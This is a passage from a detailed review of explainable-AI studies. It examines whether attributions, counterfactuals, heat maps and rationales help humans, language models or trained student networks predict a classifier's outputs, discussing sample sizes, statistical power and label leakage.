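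The main predictor was GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. In the fullest version of the test, it received 20 texts with the classifier's answers and then predicted the answers on 20 others. Explanations made no detectable difference when the professions had their real names, but they clearly improved the predictions when the researchers replaced those names with labels such as "Class_0". Local explanations added nothing once the predictor had the global ones, so the result from the artificial linear model may not apply to the four methods, which are all local.

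A gain under anonymous labels can be a form of leakage, in which the explanations reveal what the labels mean. Such a gain doesn't necessarily show that the explanations were informative about the classifier. If an explanation links Class_0 to words about surgery, the predictor learns that Class_0 means "surgeon" and can then classify the biographies without knowing anything about the classifier. To test this, Poché and colleagues invented a dummy method whose "concepts" are the names of the classes. With anonymous labels, the dummy method's accuracy was 13.8 percentage points above the condition without explanations and 2.2 points above the best real method. With the real names visible, it added only 0.2 points.

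With the real names, concept-based explanations helped most, but even they generally added only one to three points to the scores of the three newer predictors that benefited. Rationales did not reliably help any of the three, and feature attributions helped only one, Qwen-3.5-9B. The researchers also compared ten attribution methods, including Integrated Gradients, and found no statistically significant difference in any of the 45 pairs.

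One comparison suggests that the predictors barely used the content of the explanations. For biographies of dentists, physicians and surgeons, one method explained the class "dentist" with a concept that counted against it, described by words like "Scholarship", "Professor" and "Faculty". Another method used a concept that counted in favour, with words like "Dentistry" and "teeth". The second concept describes dentists better, but mean accuracy was 71.2 per cent with either method.

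The predictors' own judgement of the texts interfered with predicting the classifier's answers. Without any examples or explanations, they gave the correct sentiment for IMDB film reviews more than 90 per cent of the time, but they matched the classifier only about half the time because it was wrong on half of these reviews by design. Explicitly telling a predictor to reproduce the classifier's answers, even where it disagreed, generally made its predictions worse.

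These predictors had at most 15 billion parameters and, unlike GPT-4 in ALMANACS, did not reason in writing before answering. A larger model that reasons at length might well distinguish how the classifier tends to answer from how it would answer itself. Still, the experiments show that a language model can predict equally well with a good and a bad explanation, so equal scores in such a test are weak evidence that two explanations are equally informative.

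### How far the objections to ALMANACS reach

The weakness of the two 2023 target models is a serious objection to the result for rationalisations, especially since Mayne and colleagues found gains with far more capable models, though in an altered-input test. The objection is weaker for counterfactuals, attention and Integrated Gradients, because those methods don't depend on how well the model writes.

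Mills and colleagues examined model size and capability in an appendix, but only on one topic and with logistic regression as the predictor. Because they tested no explanations there, the results can show whether more capable models' answers are easier or harder to predict from simple features of the question, but not whether explanations of those models would help.

The predictor, GPT-4, is also old by now, as are GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 Turbo, the models Mills and colleagues compared it with. A current model would be very unlikely to get the sign of a sigmoid wrong, and might learn more from ten examples. There seems to be no published rerun of ALMANACS with newer target models or a newer predictor, so we don't know how much newer models would change the scores.

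The null result could also come from showing GPT-4 too few examples. It saw only ten at a time, and explanations that each reveal little about one answer could still form a pattern that becomes visible over hundreds. The best reply is that these were the ten most relevant examples, and that few people would read more before judging a model. *ConSim* also gave its predictor twenty examples and found no added value in local explanations, but this is only a partial answer because twenty is still far fewer than hundreds.

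Choosing the most similar questions also strengthened the control. If Vicuna gave ten applicants much like Priya probabilities around 0.7, then 0.7 is a reasonable guess for Priya without any explanation, and an explanation has to improve on it. This seems to be the right comparison, because anyone who has an explanation of an answer also has the answer, and with a weaker control, explanations would get credit for what the examples can do alone. The control still left room for improvement.

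Converting attributions into lists of tokens is harder to defend, because it removed the direction of every effect. Some simplification was reasonable, since most readers can't do much with hundreds of decimal numbers. The format made a large difference in Hong and Roth's comparison of attributions and rationales. Their target models answered questions about a passage of text, and GPT-5-mini predicted each model's answer to a second question about the same passage. The attribution method changed parts of the passage and measured how the answer's probability changed. Naming the single most important word changed GPT-5-mini's accuracy by between −1.1 and +0.6 points, depending on the target model, while quoting the most important sentence raised it by 9.9 to 16.9 points.

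Part of that gain has little to do with explaining the model. The predictor saw the questions but not the passage, so any quoted sentence could supply facts that help with the second question. For one target model, Llama-3-8B, a random sentence raised accuracy by 4.5 points and the highest-scoring sentence raised it by 16.9. The difference may reflect what mattered to the model, but high-scoring sentences may also just contain more of the facts people ask about. With DeepSeek-R1 as the predictor, the highest-scoring sentence raised accuracy by only 3.9 points. In ALMANACS the predictor could read every question in full, so quoting its sentences would have added no facts, and a better format would probably have helped less.

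For attention weights and Integrated Gradients, then, the ALMANACS result is mainly evidence against unsigned lists of words. The counterfactual result is the hardest to attribute to the test, because counterfactuals look just like the examples GPT-4 was already using to make its predictions, apart from the label.

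## Experiments with people as the predictors

In ALMANACS, GPT-4 saw attributions only as lists of words. In experiments with people, participants usually saw more, such as signed weights, coloured highlights or heat maps over a picture. If attributions did badly in ALMANACS only because the lists left out so much, people who saw the fuller versions should have predicted better than people who saw no explanation. In most experiments they didn't, although several were too small to detect anything but a very large gain. The clear gains came mostly when the target model followed a simple rule.

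### The study that set the design

Much of the later work borrows from the 2020 study by Hase and Bansal, which combined separate test items, a no-explanation control, a balance of right and wrong model outputs, and a rule against skipping items. The participants were 32 undergraduates with at least one course in computer science or statistics. One target model classified sentences from film reviews as positive or negative, and the other predicted from personal records whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. In the forward test, participants studied 16 examples with the model's outputs and predicted the outputs on 16 or 32 new inputs. They then studied the same 16 examples with explanations and predicted the outputs on the same new inputs again. In the altered-input test, participants also made each prediction twice, and saw explanations of the original inputs only in the second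 round. After exclusions and some repeat sessions, the study had 39 tests with 2,166 responses.

Hase and Bansal compared five methods. LIME makes many slightly changed copies of an input, records the target model's output on each, and fits a simple sum to those outputs:

$$g(z) = w_0 + \sum_j w_j z_j.$$

For a review, z_j is 1 if word j is present and 0 if not, and g approximates the model's probability of "positive" for sentences close to the original. Participants saw the five selected words with their weights, the baseline w₀ and the total. One review calls a film a "cynical and serious look at teenage boys". Its baseline is 0.54 and the weights are +0.15 for "look", +0.10 for "best", −0.08 for "teenagers", −0.12 for "they" and −0.18 for "cynical". The baseline and weights add up to 0.41, so the prediction is negative. The altered version replaces "cynical" with "crass" and "serious"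 with "deliberate". Without "cynical" the total would rise to 0.59, which is positive, but LIME gives no weight for "crass", so the participant has to guess whether the model treats the two words alike.

The Prototype method classifies an input by comparing it with stored examples. A neural network g turns the input into a vector, and the score of class c is its similarity to the closest prototype of that class:

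$$f(x)_c = \max_{p \in P_c} e^{-\lVert g(x) - p \rVert^2}.$$

Participants saw the closest prototype and any words or variables that were important to the match. This method is itself a classifier, so these participants were predicting a different model from everyone else. The two models were about equally accurate, but a classifier that compares cases may be easier to predict from cases.

Anchor gives a rule, for instance that the output will almost certainly stay positive as long as the word "bittersweet" is present. Decision Boundary is the stepwise counterfactual explanation described earlier, and Composite combines the other four methods. The table gives the change in accuracy between the two rounds, in percentage points, with 95 per cent confidence intervals. The left two columns and the right two group the same responses differently.

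| Method | Film reviews | Incomes | Forward test | Altered-input test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | +0.99 ± 9.58 | +11.25 ± 8.83 | +5.70 ± 9.05 | +5.25 ± 10.59 |
| Anchor | +1.71 ± 9.43 | +5.01 ± 8.58 | +0.86 ± 10.48 | +5.66 ± 7.91 |
| Prototype | +3.68 ± 9.67 | +1.68 ± 10.07 | −2.64 ± 9.59 | +9.53 ± 8.55 |
| Decision Boundary | −1.93 ± 13.25 | +5.27 ± 10.08 | −0.92 ± 11.87 | +2.48 ± 11.62 |
| Composite | +3.80 ± 11.09 | +0.33 ± 10.30 | −2.07 ± 8.51 | +7.36 ± 9.38 |

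Only LIME on incomes (p = .014) and Prototype on altered inputs (p = .032) made a statistically significant difference. The Decision Boundary method's counterfactual explanations made no detectable difference for reviews or incomes, and seeing four kinds of explanation at once did not reliably help.

### How much 39 tests can show

Hase and Bansal advise caution because the intervals are wide. The following arithmetic, which does not come from their paper, shows how much caution is needed.

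LIME's result on film reviews, +0.99 ± 9.58, is compatible with a true effect anywhere from a loss of 8 points to a gain of 10. A gain of 15 points is unlikely, but the result doesn't rule out gains like the 3.8 to 10.8 points that Mayne and colleagues later measured for models' own explanations, with language models as predictors.

An interval of ± 9 points corresponds to a standard error of about 4.6. The true effect would have to be about 2.8 standard errors, or 13 points, for the study to have an 80 per cent chance of a significant result. If an explanation added 5 points, the result would not be significant about four times out of five. Detecting an effect of that size with 80 per cent probability would take between six and seven times as much data, or roughly 260 tests instead of 39.

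Low power also inflates the gains that reach significance. With intervals of ± 9 points, only estimates above about 9 points can be significant. If a method's true gain is 5 points, any significant estimate will be nearly double that or more. Even if LIME and Prototype do help, their estimated gains of 11.25 and 9.53 points are probably too high.

If no method had any effect, each of the 20 comparisons would still have a 5 per cent chance of coming out significant, so one false success would be expected on average. If the comparisons were independent, the chance of two or more would be about 26 per cent, but they overlap, so this figure is only a rough guide. The usual strict correction divides the threshold of .05 by 20, giving .0025, and the p-values of .014 and .032 are both well above that.

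The 39 tests were also spread over ten combinations of method and data, so LIME's success on incomes probably rests on three or four students, which is very few for estimating how much people differ. A larger study should have followed up both successes, but by themselves they are weak evidence. The other 18 comparisons do not rule out small gains or small losses.

Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) also object, in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, that everyone did the round without explanations first, so practice could account for some of the improvement. The table gives this some support, since all five methods show a gain in the altered-input test, averaging about 6 points, while the average change in the forward test is close to zero. Explanations may help more when they appear next to the input they explain, as Hase and Bansal suggest for Prototype, or people may do better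 when they see the same pair of sentences a second time. A group that did both rounds without explanations could have distinguished between these possibilities.

Some researchers plan their sample size in advance. In *Are Visual Explanations Useful?*, Chu, Roy and Andreas (2020) asked people to guess ages from photographs with a model's help. They calculated beforehand that they needed 546 guesses per condition to detect a difference of one year, and then collected over 800. This task differs from predicting the model, because participants were estimating the true age.

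### Predicting and editing hotel reviews

Arora, Pruthi and colleagues (2021), in *Explain, Edit, and Understand*, tested explanations under more favourable conditions. Some of Hase and Bansal's participants had struggled during the test to remember what they had learned from the examples, so Arora and colleagues put one test item after every two training items. Participants could also edit a text and see the model's answer and confidence update within seconds. During training, the highlighted words updated too.

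The target models classified hotel reviews as genuine or fake. People are only about 60 per cent accurate at this task, so participants had few firm opinions of their own to confuse with the model's. The main target model, an early transformer called BERT, was 89.8 per cent accurate. For each review, participants first guessed the model's answer. They then had three minutes to edit the text so that the model would change its answer, without altering the experience the review described. They could change "My husband and I" to "We", for example, but not invent a complaint about rude staff. This returns to the original 2017 task, in which people had to come up with the change themselves.

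The 173 participants, in groups of about 25, each worked on 20 training reviews and 10 test reviews. They saw explanations only during training, after making their guess. Participants made an average of 7.5 edits per review, so each saw the model's output on about 225 texts, compared with 16 examples in Hase and Bansal's forward test.

Two groups saw highlights from LIME or Integrated Gradients. Two others got explanations based on a global approximation of BERT, a linear model that Arora and colleagues trained to imitate it on about 13,700 further hotel reviews. The linear model agreed with BERT on 88.2 per cent of these reviews. One group saw each review's words highlighted according to the linear model's weights. The other saw the same highlights and a list of the 20 words that pointed most strongly to "genuine" and the 20 that pointed most strongly to "fake".

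| Explanation during training | Correct predictions of BERT (%) | Successful edits in training (%) | Successful edits in test (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.1 | 15.0 | 12.4 |
| LIME | 56.4 | 14.4 | 7.7 |
| Integrated Gradients | 56.6 | 23.6 | 13.6 |
| Weights from the linear imitation | 60.5 | 32.2 | 21.3 |
| The same weights and 40 cue words | 55.7 | 40.6 | 31.6 |

No explanation reliably improved people's predictions. The interval for LIME's effect runs from −5.5 to +5.4 points, which is much narrower than Hase and Bansal's and makes a large gain unlikely. However, the accuracy figures include every guess starting with the first training review, when participants had not yet seen any explanations, so they would understate a gain that built up slowly.

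In the editing task, Integrated Gradients helped people change BERT's answer while the highlights were visible, but the advantage almost disappeared when the highlights were removed. People had learned little that they could apply to the next review. LIME's highlights did not help even while visible, although people often followed them, and 67 per cent of the words they replaced first were among the 20 per cent that LIME highlighted most.

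The cue words still had an effect at test, where they raised the share of successful edits from 12.4 to 31.6 per cent. The interval for the difference, 10.8 to 26.6 points, is well above zero, so chance is an unlikely explanation. About one edit in five at test involved a cue word, so participants had evidently remembered some of them.

Yet the same group correctly predicted only 55.7 per cent of BERT's answers, slightly fewer than the group without explanations. This is probably because editing and predicting require different knowledge. Someone who knows a few words that push BERT's answer towards "genuine" can keep adding them until the answer changes, using the confidence display as a guide. To predict the answer for a new review, that person has to weigh all its words against one another. Arora and colleagues make a similar argument for including the editing task.

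They also ran the experiment with a linear classifier as the target model and showed people its true weights. These explanations were faithful by construction, but people predicted 54.5 per cent of the outputs with them and 53.1 per cent without. GPT-4 had gained a lot from the weights of the artificial linear model in ALMANACS, but that model had five variables, while this one had a weight for each word in its vocabulary. Similarly, anyone able to add up all the weights of the linear imitation of BERT would have predicted BERT far better than 57 per cent of the time. The information was there in a simple form, but people could not use it.

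Pruthi and colleagues ran a smaller human study alongside their experiments with trained student models. They showed 30 crowdworkers 40 film reviews with highlighted words and the model's outputs, then asked them to predict the outputs on 20 others. The model had misclassified half the reviews. People who had seen LIME's highlights got 68 per cent right, those with attention-based highlights 69 per cent, and those with random highlights 75 per cent. None of the differences is statistically significant. With ten people per group and 20 predictions each, a 7-point difference could be due to chance even if all the predictions were independent. No group went without highlights, so we can't tell from this experiment whether random highlights are harmless. The results do suggest that LIME and attention are unlikely to be far better than highlighting words at random.

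### Heat maps on images

The first careful test of whether heat maps help people predict a model's behaviour was discouraging, even though heat maps might seem to suit people better than word weights because they show at a glance where the model found its evidence. In *Do Explanations make VQA Models more Predictable to a Human?*, Chandrasekaran, Prabhu and colleagues (2018) studied a model that answers questions about images, such as "What color is the umbrella?" They had 280 crowdworkers predict either the model's exact answer or whether it would be right.

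In some conditions, participants learned after each of 50 training images what the model had done. This feedback raised their accuracy on 50 new images from 21 to 51 per cent when predicting the model's exact answer, and by 13 points when predicting whether it would be right or wrong. People noticed, for example, that the model tends to answer "no" to "Is it raining?" whatever the picture shows, and that it answers "What time is it?" with words like "daytime" instead of a clock time.

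Adding explanations to the feedback made no significant difference. Chandrasekaran and colleagues tested attention maps, a bar chart of the model's confidence in its top five answers, and Grad-CAM, which uses gradients inside the network to make a heat map. In most conditions people also saw the explanation of the test image itself, so any leakage would have made the explanations look more helpful. When the researchers tried the tasks themselves, they found it easy to see patterns in the explanations that weren't there.

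In one condition, people saw the explanations only during training, and the researchers compared this with feedback alone. The feedback-only condition appears to be the no-explanation control that Hase and Bansal, two years later, said no earlier study had included.

In *Evaluating the Utility of Model Explanations for Model Development* (2023), Im, Andreas and Zhou asked 43 people with experience in machine learning to predict whether a model that detected trains and buses would change its answer when part of the picture was blurred. Participants were right 56.9 per cent of the time without explanations, and between 58.3 and 65.3 per cent of the time with two kinds of heat map, Grad-CAM and SmoothGrad (which averages gradients over noisy copies of the picture). None of these gains was statistically significant, which is unsurprising with about six people per condition and intervals of more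 than 10 points either way.

The study included an artificial "oracle" map to show how much a heat map could help at best. In a second task, people had to say which of two models was more likely to classify a picture correctly, and the difference between the two oracle maps always indicated the right choice. Participants with these maps chose correctly only 75.6 per cent of the time, compared with 67.8 per cent for people without maps. The small sample can explain why this difference was not significant, but not why people with the maps were wrong about a quarter of the time. They evidently didn't work out how to read the maps. A real heat map could have done poorly in this study for the same reason.

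In the blurring task, heat maps may even have distracted people from a useful rule. When the model had found no train or bus, blurring never changed its answer. Afterwards, 83 per cent of people without explanations described this pattern, compared with 12.5 per cent of those who saw real heat maps. The comparison is only suggestive, because the 83 per cent was about five people out of six.

Other experiments with images did find gains. In *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020), people correctly predicted 60.7 per cent of an image classifier's outcomes with heat maps and 55.1 per cent without them, a difference that was only just significant (p = .045).

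The strongest positive evidence comes from Colin and colleagues. They recruited 1,150 people, assigned each to a single condition and analysed about 240 in each of three main experiments. In every experiment, participants went through three rounds of five training images and seven test images. Heat maps accompanied only the training images, which people could look at again during the test. One group got maps that marked eye-catching parts of the picture and were not based on the model, to check whether any map would help by making people pay more attention.

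The table gives the average percentage of correct predictions over the three rounds for some of the methods.

| Map shown in training | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.6 | 75.2 | 59.9 |
| Uninformative | 58.6 | 76.7 | 56.1 |
| Integrated Gradients | 71.1 | 83.4 | 58.7 |
| SmoothGrad | 74.0 | 85.0 | 55.6 |
| Grad-CAM | 82.5 | 82.6 | 53.7 |

The model in the first experiment told huskies from wolves by the background, such as snow or grass. Grad-CAM raised people's accuracy by about 21 points, and SmoothGrad also helped significantly. In the second experiment, the model distinguished two families of plants by their leaves, which the researchers had chosen so that shape alone would not reveal the answer. Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad helped significantly, by 8 and 10 points. The third experiment used pictures of kit foxes and red foxes that the model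 often confused. None of the six methods improved predictions, and people's average accuracy was lower with most of them than without maps.

The same technique can help a good deal with one model and not at all with another, so it is hard to say in general whether heat maps work. Smaller studies that found no benefit are also less conclusive, because they may have used the wrong kind of task as well as too few people.

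### People's opinions of explanations

Hase and Bansal tested whether people's ratings of explanations, which are much easier to collect than tests of their predictions, went with more correct predictions in the altered-input test. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether each explanation showed why the system "thought what it did". Raising the rating from 4 to 5 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 points for film reviews and between −2.6 and +5.3 points for incomes, so they found no evidence of a link, though a modest one remains possible. Composite explanations were among the best rated for both kinds of data, yet they changed accuracy on incomes by only 0.33 points.

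In *Why do These Match?*, Plummer, Vasileva and colleagues (2019) found a starker mismatch. Their model chose which of two fashion items went better with a third. Participants predicted its choice correctly 66.0 per cent of the time without explanations and 56.7 per cent with heat maps, but everyone who saw the heat maps called them helpful. The study spread 59 people over seven conditions and reports no intervals, so the drop in accuracy may be due to chance. It still shows that people can find heat maps helpful without predicting well with them.

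*An Evaluation of Explanation Methods for Black-Box Detectors of Machine-Generated Text* (Schoenegger, Xia and Roth, 2024) repeated Hase and Bansal's four-step procedure with programs that detect text written by language models. People rated LIME's explanations the most useful of three kinds, but they predicted the detectors' outputs less accurately after seeing them. They predicted best with SHAP, another attribution method. SHAP displays word scores in much the same way as LIME, so people had little chance of telling from an explanation's appearance which of the two would help them.

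People give decent ratings even to meaningless explanations. In Chu and colleagues' age-guessing experiment, participants gave heat maps from Integrated Gradients 5.37 out of 7 for being reasonable and easy to understand. Random maps that marked the background instead of the face still got 4.71.

People may especially like counterfactual explanations. In *Features of Explainability*, Warren, Keane and Byrne (2022) had 127 people predict whether a simulated app would classify someone as over the alcohol limit for driving. Some read counterfactual explanations (e.g. John would have been under the limit with 3 units instead of 5), others read causal ones (e.g. John was over the limit because he drank 5 units), and a control group read only that John was over the limit. Everyone got feedback during training and then predicted new cases without help. People who had read counterfactual explanations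 predicted better than the control group but no better than those who had read causal ones. They were still more satisfied with their explanations and trusted them more.

*Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities* (2025) describes the opposite mismatch in a study by Wang and Yin, where counterfactual explanations improved people's predictions without reliably making them more confident. Ratings may still be useful for finding out which explanations people are willing to read, but they have been a poor measure of how well people will predict the model.

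People may judge their own answers better than they judge explanations. In *Keeping Parts Honest* (November 2026), an image study, participants rated their confidence on a four-step scale, averaging 2.95 when they were correct and 2.32 when they were wrong. The study also reports how often participants picked the model's predicted class. This figure can rank explanation methods, but it can't show whether any of them helps without a no-explanation control.

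Controlled studies with people are difficult to scale, as Poché and colleagues note, so they have become less common and language models now do much of the predicting. One exception is Hong and Roth's 2026 study, which tested people as well as language models on models' explanations of their own answers.

### What the successes have in common

Colin and colleagues asked why heat maps failed for the foxes. The fox maps were not noticeably more complicated than the others, and they were no less faithful by a standard measure, which is how far the model's score drops when the highlighted pixels are removed. Across the experiments, methods that did well on this measure were, if anything, slightly less useful to people.

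Colin and colleagues favour the explanation that a heat map shows which part of an image affects the model's answer, but not what about that part matters. For the huskies and wolves, knowing the location is nearly enough, because people who know that the background matters can see for themselves whether there is snow. But if a map marks a fox's ear, people still don't know whether the model responds to its size, shape or colour. Colin and colleagues measured how similar the highlighted regions of the two classes looked, and found that maps helped less when the regions were more alike. They tested only three pairs of classes, so this explanation is plausible but not established.

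Plummer and colleagues found a similar pattern. People who saw a heat map and the name of an attribute that mattered to the match, such as "golden" or "striped", correctly predicted 68.9 per cent of the model's choices on fashion items and 61.3 per cent on animals. People who saw only heat maps predicted 56.7 and 53.8 per cent. Naming an attribute can give people information that a heat map leaves out, although these groups were as small as the others in that study.

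The complexity of the target model's rule probably matters even more. Warren and colleagues' app used a standard formula with five inputs, most of which people already associate with drunkenness. Arora and colleagues cite an experiment on models that estimate property prices, in which people could predict a linear model with two features but not one with eight. Both models were linear and differed mainly in how much people had to keep in mind. The hotel review results also fit this pattern, since even a linear classifier's true weights did not help people predict it.

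It also matters whether the features in an explanation come up again. Every income record has the same fields, so a weight for education in one record may carry over to the next, but a word that LIME highlights in one film review may never appear in another. This could be why LIME did better on incomes than on reviews in Hase and Bansal's study, if that difference was real. In one item from that study, Anchor's entire explanation for the sentence "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" was the word "bittersweet". The altered version said "teary" instead, so the rule no longer applied and couldn't show participants that the model's answer would change. Across all the methods, only 7 of 13 responses to this item were correct. Arora and colleagues' cue words avoided this problem because they were drawn from thousands of reviews and so were likely to be useful again.

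An explanation can only add what people don't learn from the examples. People learned the question-answering model's habits quite well from 50 rounds of feedback. But people who looked at huskies and wolves paid attention to the animals, so without a map they could miss the snow even after many examples. The largest gain in these experiments came from pointing out something simple that people were overlooking.

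None of these conditions guarantees success. Several methods helped people with the leaves, even though the leaves differed in fine details such as their veins and edges, and the argument about foxes implies that a map of where to look should not have been enough. The ten people who annotated ALMANACS questions gained only on hiring decisions, and it isn't obvious why hiring should be simpler than the other topics. The studies also differ in their participants, target models and displays, so comparing them can suggest what makes an explanation useful but can't isolate it. Isolating it would take an experiment like the one with two and eight features, repeated with and without explanations and with enough people to detect a gain of 5 points.

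## Models trained to imitate another model from its explanations

People could not predict the hotel review classifiers even when they saw a linear model's true weights, because nobody can add up thousands of word weights by eye. A neural network can, so Pruthi and colleagues replaced the human predictor with a student, a second network trained to imitate the target model. Their experiments, from 2020 and 2021, used small models of that time. Of the explanations tested, attention weights and Integrated Gradients worked best, although neither helped GPT-4 in ALMANACS.

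### How a student learns from highlighted words

The target model was a BERT classifier that labelled film reviews as positive or negative with 93.5 per cent accuracy. Each student trained on between 1,000 and 8,000 reviews with the target model's outputs. In the explanation conditions, it also learned which tenth of each review's tokens an attribution method had scored highest. The test reviews came without highlights, which prevents leakage at test time. The score is the simulation accuracy,

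$$A(f_S, f_T) = \mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathbf{1}\{f_S(x) = f_T(x)\}\big],$$

where f_T is the target model and f_S the student. The indicator **1** is 1 when the two give the same output and 0 otherwise, so A is the share of test reviews on which they agree.

A network can't read a highlight the way a person does, so the training procedure has to build it in. One way is attention regularisation, which adds a penalty when the student's attention differs from the highlights:

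$$L = -\log p(\hat{y} \mid x) + \lambda\, D(\alpha_{\text{exp}} \,\|\, \alpha_{\text{student}}).$$

The first term is the usual loss for predicting the target model's output ŷ. In the second term, D is the KL divergence, α_student is the student's attention over the tokens, and α_exp divides nearly all its weight equally among the highlighted tokens. If "dreadful" is the only highlighted token and it gets a quarter of the student's attention, the penalty is about λ × ln 4, or 1.39λ. If the share rises to half, the penalty falls to 0.69λ.

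The other way is joint prediction. The student learns to output both the label and the highlights e, using mostly the same parameters for the two tasks:

$$L = -\log p(\hat{y} \mid x) - \log p(e \mid x).$$

If the highlights are related to the label, learning to predict them should improve the internal representation the student uses for the label.

Pruthi and colleagues first checked that a student could benefit from good explanations. They used film reviews in which people had marked the passages that supported the verdict, and trained students to predict the human labels. With 600 reviews, attention regularisation raised accuracy from 75.5 to 81.5 per cent. The more marks the researchers deleted at random, the less accurate the students became (a correlation of −0.72).

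### Which highlights helped

Like attention and Integrated Gradients, other pairs of methods also mostly pick out different words. The table shows the percentage of highlighted tokens that each pair shared, where random choices would share 10 per cent.

| | LIME | Gradient norm | Layer conductance | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 15 | 30 | 22 | 24 |
| Integrated Gradients | 16 | 22 | 49 | |
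| Layer conductance | 16 | 19 | | |
| Gradient norm | 13 | | | |

Gradient norm is the size of the plain gradient for each token. Layer conductance applies the idea of Integrated Gradients to a layer inside the network, which probably explains why it and Integrated Gradients agree on half their tokens.

The next table gives the change in simulation accuracy, in percentage points, compared with a student trained on the same reviews without explanations. The BiLSTM is an older type of network that processes text word by word in both directions. This version has no attention mechanism. DeepLIFT compares the network's response to the input with its response to a reference input. "Trivial" highlights mark the first tenth of the review if the output is positive and the next tenth if it is negative.

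| Highlights | BERT, attention regularisation, 1,000 reviews | BERT, attention regularisation, 2,000 | BERT, joint prediction, 8,000 | BiLSTM, joint prediction, 4,000 | BiLSTM, joint prediction, 8,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | +2.4 | +2.6 | +1.7 | +7.0 | +3.2 |
| Integrated Gradients | +1.1 | +1.0 | +0.3 | +7.7 | +2.2 |
| Layer conductance | +0.8 | +0.9 | −0.2 | +8.4 | +2.3 |
| DeepLIFT | +0.5 | +0.8 | −0.8 | +3.7 | +1.0 |
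| Gradient × input | +0.2 | −0.4 | −0.4 | +5.9 | +0.7 |
| Gradient norm | +0.1 | −0.2 | −0.7 | +6.2 | +1.8 |
| LIME | −0.2 | 0.0 | +0.1 | +6.0 | +2.0 |
| Random | −0.9 | −0.2 | −0.4 | +4.7 | +1.3 |
| Trivial | −8.7 | −4.3 | −1.1 | +6.3 | +0.6 |

Attention clearly helped the BERT students most. Integrated Gradients came second but helped much less, and LIME and the plain gradients made almost no difference. Attention's gains look small because the control students already agreed with the target model more than 90 per cent of the time, but students with attention highlights slightly outdid students trained without explanations on four times as many reviews. With highlights on 1,000 reviews, a student agreed with the target model 93.9 per cent of the time, compared with 93.6 per cent for one trained on 4,000 reviews without them. A student with highlights on 2,000 reviews also did slightly better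 than one trained on 8,000 without them.

The BiLSTM student's large gains need more caution, because even random highlights raised its accuracy by 4.7 points with 4,000 reviews. Much of the gain therefore came from having a second task to learn, regardless of the highlights. Attention was only 2.3 points better than random highlights, and LIME only 1.3 points better. Trivial highlights did better than LIME, which contradicts the paper's statement that they do not outperform the control. That statement holds for the BERT students with attention regularisation, which the trivial highlights made much less accurate.

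The students learned more than how to tell praise from complaint, though that alone would have produced high agreement because the target model was usually right. A student that labelled every review correctly would have agreed with the target model only about 93.5 per cent of the time, since the target model mislabelled the other 6.5 per cent. The BERT student trained with attention highlights on 8,000 reviews reached 96.6 per cent agreement, so it must have reproduced at least 3.1 of those 6.5 percentage points of errors, or nearly half. The control reached 94.9 per cent, so it must have reproduced at least about a fifth. These are lower bounds, so they don't prove that the highlights passed on the target model's mistakes.

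Explanations usually help less as the number of examples grows. The passages that people marked added 6.0 points with 600 reviews and 2.9 with 1,200. In another experiment, on question answering, the target model's explanations linked phrases in the question to phrases in the passage that referred to the same thing. They raised the student's score by 7.9 points with 250 examples and 2.9 with 4,000, but made no difference with 16,000, because the student then had enough outputs to learn the pattern without them.

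### Why the same methods did not help GPT-4

In ALMANACS, GPT-4 read only ten explained examples in a prompt, whereas the students adjusted their weights over at least a thousand. Slightly informative highlights could plausibly help over a thousand reviews without having a measurable effect over ten. This is a conjecture, since Pruthi and colleagues didn't give their highlights to a predictor that reads them in a prompt.

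A second possible reason is that attention regularisation steers the student's attention, which may favour attention-based explanations. However, attention highlights also helped students that used joint prediction, and they helped the BiLSTM that had no attention to steer. Attention highlights can therefore help without steering, though steering may increase the gain.

Another possible explanation is the similarity between the student and the target model, but the evidence for it is mixed. With attention regularisation, attention highlights beat Integrated Gradients by 1.3 to 1.6 points when the student had the same architecture as the target model. The two methods were about equal for a BiLSTM student with an attention mechanism, where attention was 0.3 points ahead with 1,000 reviews and 0.9 points behind with 2,000. Similarity may explain why attention came first, but it doesn't explain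 why both methods helped.

In *Evaluating Explainable AI Attribution Methods in Neural Machine Translation*, Nourbakhsh, Lamsiyah and colleagues (2026) train students to translate, inserting a table of attribution scores, one for each pair of source and target words, into the student's attention. Attention scores from a target model with the student's architecture were among the most helpful for all three language pairs. Attention scores from mBART, a larger multilingual model, worsened German-to-English translation with three of the four ways of inserting them, but greatly improved French-to-English translation with the best one. They also trained a transformer to reproduce each method's scores, and found that the easier the scores were to reproduce, the more they helped the student. Such a test may favour explanations that resemble what a transformer would compute anyway.

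The absolute gains reached 28.8 points, on a 100-point scale of overlap with a reference translation, when the target model shared the student's architecture. These gains are weak evidence of how much explanations help, because the student receives the attribution scores at test time as well as in training, and the method computes them from the finished translation that the student has to produce. Nourbakhsh and colleagues call this an oracle setting and use the results only to rank the methods.

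The two tests also differ in their material. Words like "dreadful" appear in many film reviews and usually mean the same thing, while ALMANACS is designed to test on values that never appear in training. Nobody has tested the effect of this difference separately from the others. The format matters less than the ALMANACS result suggested, because the students also received selected tokens without their scores. Giving a student the full attention weights instead of the top tenth added 0.9 points with 500 reviews and only 0.1 with 2,000.

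Hong and Roth came closest to a direct comparison in 2026, when they gave the same explanations to one language model to read and to another, the student, to train on. The student was Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which has about 3 billion parameters. One version of it learned only the target model's answers to questions about a passage, and the other also learned to write the explanations. At test time, the student saw a new question and the passage, but no explanation.

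Quoting the most important sentence changed the student's accuracy by only −1.0 to +0.2 points, although it had helped GPT-5-mini considerably. If training were the decisive advantage, the attributions should have helped the student more. The most likely reason they didn't is that the student could read the passage and GPT-5-mini couldn't. This strengthens the suspicion that much of GPT-5-mini's gain came from learning about the passage, not about the model being explained.

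However, the student's result is only weak evidence against attributions in general. Four of the nine differences between students with and without attributions were exactly zero, which suggests that the extra training barely affected the answers. Learning to copy out an important sentence also differs from marking important words. Step-by-step reasoning did help, by 15.3 points when the target model was Llama-3-8B and 3.3 points when it was Mistral-7B. The reasons these models gave after answering added 0.5 and 4.3 points, respectively. Part of the gain from reasoning could come from general practice in answering such questions, which would help a student imitate any competent model.

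### Adjusting for explanations that give the answer away

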